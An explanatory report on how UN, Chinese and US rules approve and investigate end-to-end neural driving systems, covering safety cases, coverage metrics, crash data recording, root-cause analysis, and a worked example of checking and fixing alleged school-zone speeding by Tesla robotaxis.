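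Level 2 driver assistance comes under UN Regulation 171, not Regulation 185. An end-to-end model that drives under human supervision can therefore reach customers without the safety case that Regulation 185 requires, even if a robotaxi uses nearly the same network.

Under the new UN rules, the car must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible tests, and monitoring and reporting in service. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said that the drafts rely on these elements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The manufacturer of an end-to-end model can therefore choose suitable evidence, but approval depends heavily on how an assessor judges claims 3 and 4.

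The assessor has some ways to test those claims. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, says authorities may require demonstrations, audits or additional tests. Under guidance proposed by the European Commission and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor could run its own tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. For an end-to-end model, an assessor could use these tests to try variations the manufacturer had not, such as a construction site without cones.

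Simulation will probably provide many of the results. A June 2026 amendment to the draft GTR, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. A manufacturer that had compared its simulator with real drives only for bends and ordinary stops would have to disclose that, and an assessor could question its simulated results for scenarios such as a child running into the road.

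Regulation 185 also requires manufacturers to show how well their tests cover the ODD. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes paragraphs that require the safety case to give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" for reasonable coverage. The assessor then considers the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, adds that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, but the paragraphs it quotes do not rule them out, and they include real-world testing.

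The manufacturer still has to choose how to measure coverage. The European Commission's proposed guidance lists the operating environment, the car's driving abilities, types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, and states that none of these is enough alone. These categories describe scenes as people see them, and may miss differences that affect a network, as the cones affected PlanT 2.0. Sifakis's objection that nobody has a sound theory of coverage for driving therefore still applies when a coverage figure is required.

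China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It was issued on 30 July 2026 according to GlobalAutoRegs, or in August according to 肖. China's representative told a UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. Under one of these, a level 3 car whose user fails to take over must try to stop at the roadside, or at least in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, and switch on its hazard lights.

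肖 reports that a draft revision of China's road traffic law would also make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the system is active. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. Possible topics include a chapter on safety cases.

### Recorded data, root causes and explanations

The published summaries of these rules, and the paragraphs Foretellix quotes, contain no requirement to explain individual driving decisions. The UN rules require evidence of acceptable behaviour and a data storage system that makes safety-relevant records available for oversight. The provisions of GB 44721-2026 that GlobalAutoRegs summarises also describe what the car must do. On this evidence, a manufacturer could get approval for an end-to-end model without being able to explain why it braked in a particular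 case.

In May 2026, the engineering society SAE proposed guidance on collisions that involve the driving system during the manufacturer's road tests or the assessor's confirmatory tests. The manufacturer would have to analyse and explain the root cause. If the system had contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show before approval how it had addressed the causes. The proposal was for the guidance document, which is meant to help people apply the rules without adding obligations. Collisions after release come under in-service reporting.

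The value of such an analysis depends on what the assessor accepts as a root cause. Identifying low sun as the triggering condition would be enough to justify a speed restriction. Tracing the late braking to recordings of dazzled drivers would also help the assessor predict how the car will behave in headlight glare.

In a paper of 2 October 2026 for the UN's working group on automated driving, Japan says that visibility into the decisions of end-to-end systems is limited, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that root causes are hard to find after accidents. Japan proposes that the group identify the main issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then consider amendments.

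To reproduce a driving decision, an investigator needs a record of the complete sensor input, the exact version of the network and anything the network had stored from earlier frames. For a model such as Alpamayo-R1, which starts each path from random numbers, the investigator would also need those numbers. A log of speed, braking and whether the system was active is much smaller, but it only allows an investigator to reconstruct what the car did.

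Two investigations of Tesla crashes in 2026 show how much investigators can learn from basic records. In one, investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). In the other, a car crossed a median and killed a man. Tesla's data, which are partly redacted, indicate that driver assistance was engaged (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). This is important for the investigation, but it does not explain why the car left its side of the road.

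### A petition about speeding in school zones

NHTSA has opened several inquiries into Tesla's largely learned driving software. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that one, from October 2025, covered about 2.88 million cars and followed cases of cars running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. A much smaller inquiry from October 2026 illustrates clause 13 well because the alleged behaviour is easy to measure. It is only at the first stage, so the later steps here are ones Tesla could take if the allegation proves correct.

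A petition that NHTSA received on 23 September 2026 alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that 1,000 cars are involved. It lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries. NHTSA opened the file on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. It had not established a defect or cause by then, and the file records no change to the cars.

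Tesla could check the allegation without examining the neural network. It would need timestamped records of each car's position and speed, and a map showing when each school zone is active. The same check could run continuously across the fleet, which makes speeding far easier to monitor than a missed pedestrian.

Finding the cause would be harder. The network might fail to recognise the school-zone sign or its flashing lights, or it might recognise them but have learned from human drivers who sped past. Another possibility is that other software supplies a speed limit that ignores school hours. The team could test whether the car responds to the lights by driving it through the same zone with them on and off. If its speed stayed the same, the team would still have to separate the first two causes, for example by looking for internal features that respond to the lights.

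A map-based speed cap would work in all three cases, so Tesla could correct the behaviour before it knew the cause. The cap would fail in school zones that are missing from the map or whose hours have changed. Retraining the model might cover those zones too, but could change the car's behaviour elsewhere.

To check either remedy, the team could randomly sample passes through active school zones. If the car kept to the limit in all 299 sampled passes, the team could be 95% confident that it speeds in fewer than 1% of such passes. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each passed through one active zone daily would supply enough passes in a day. The team should calculate the speeding rate per pass through an active zone, because the number of incidents would fall during school holidays even if the remedy did not work. For the map-based cap, the team should also sample zones from another source, such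 as school records, because the test would otherwise miss zones that are not on the map.
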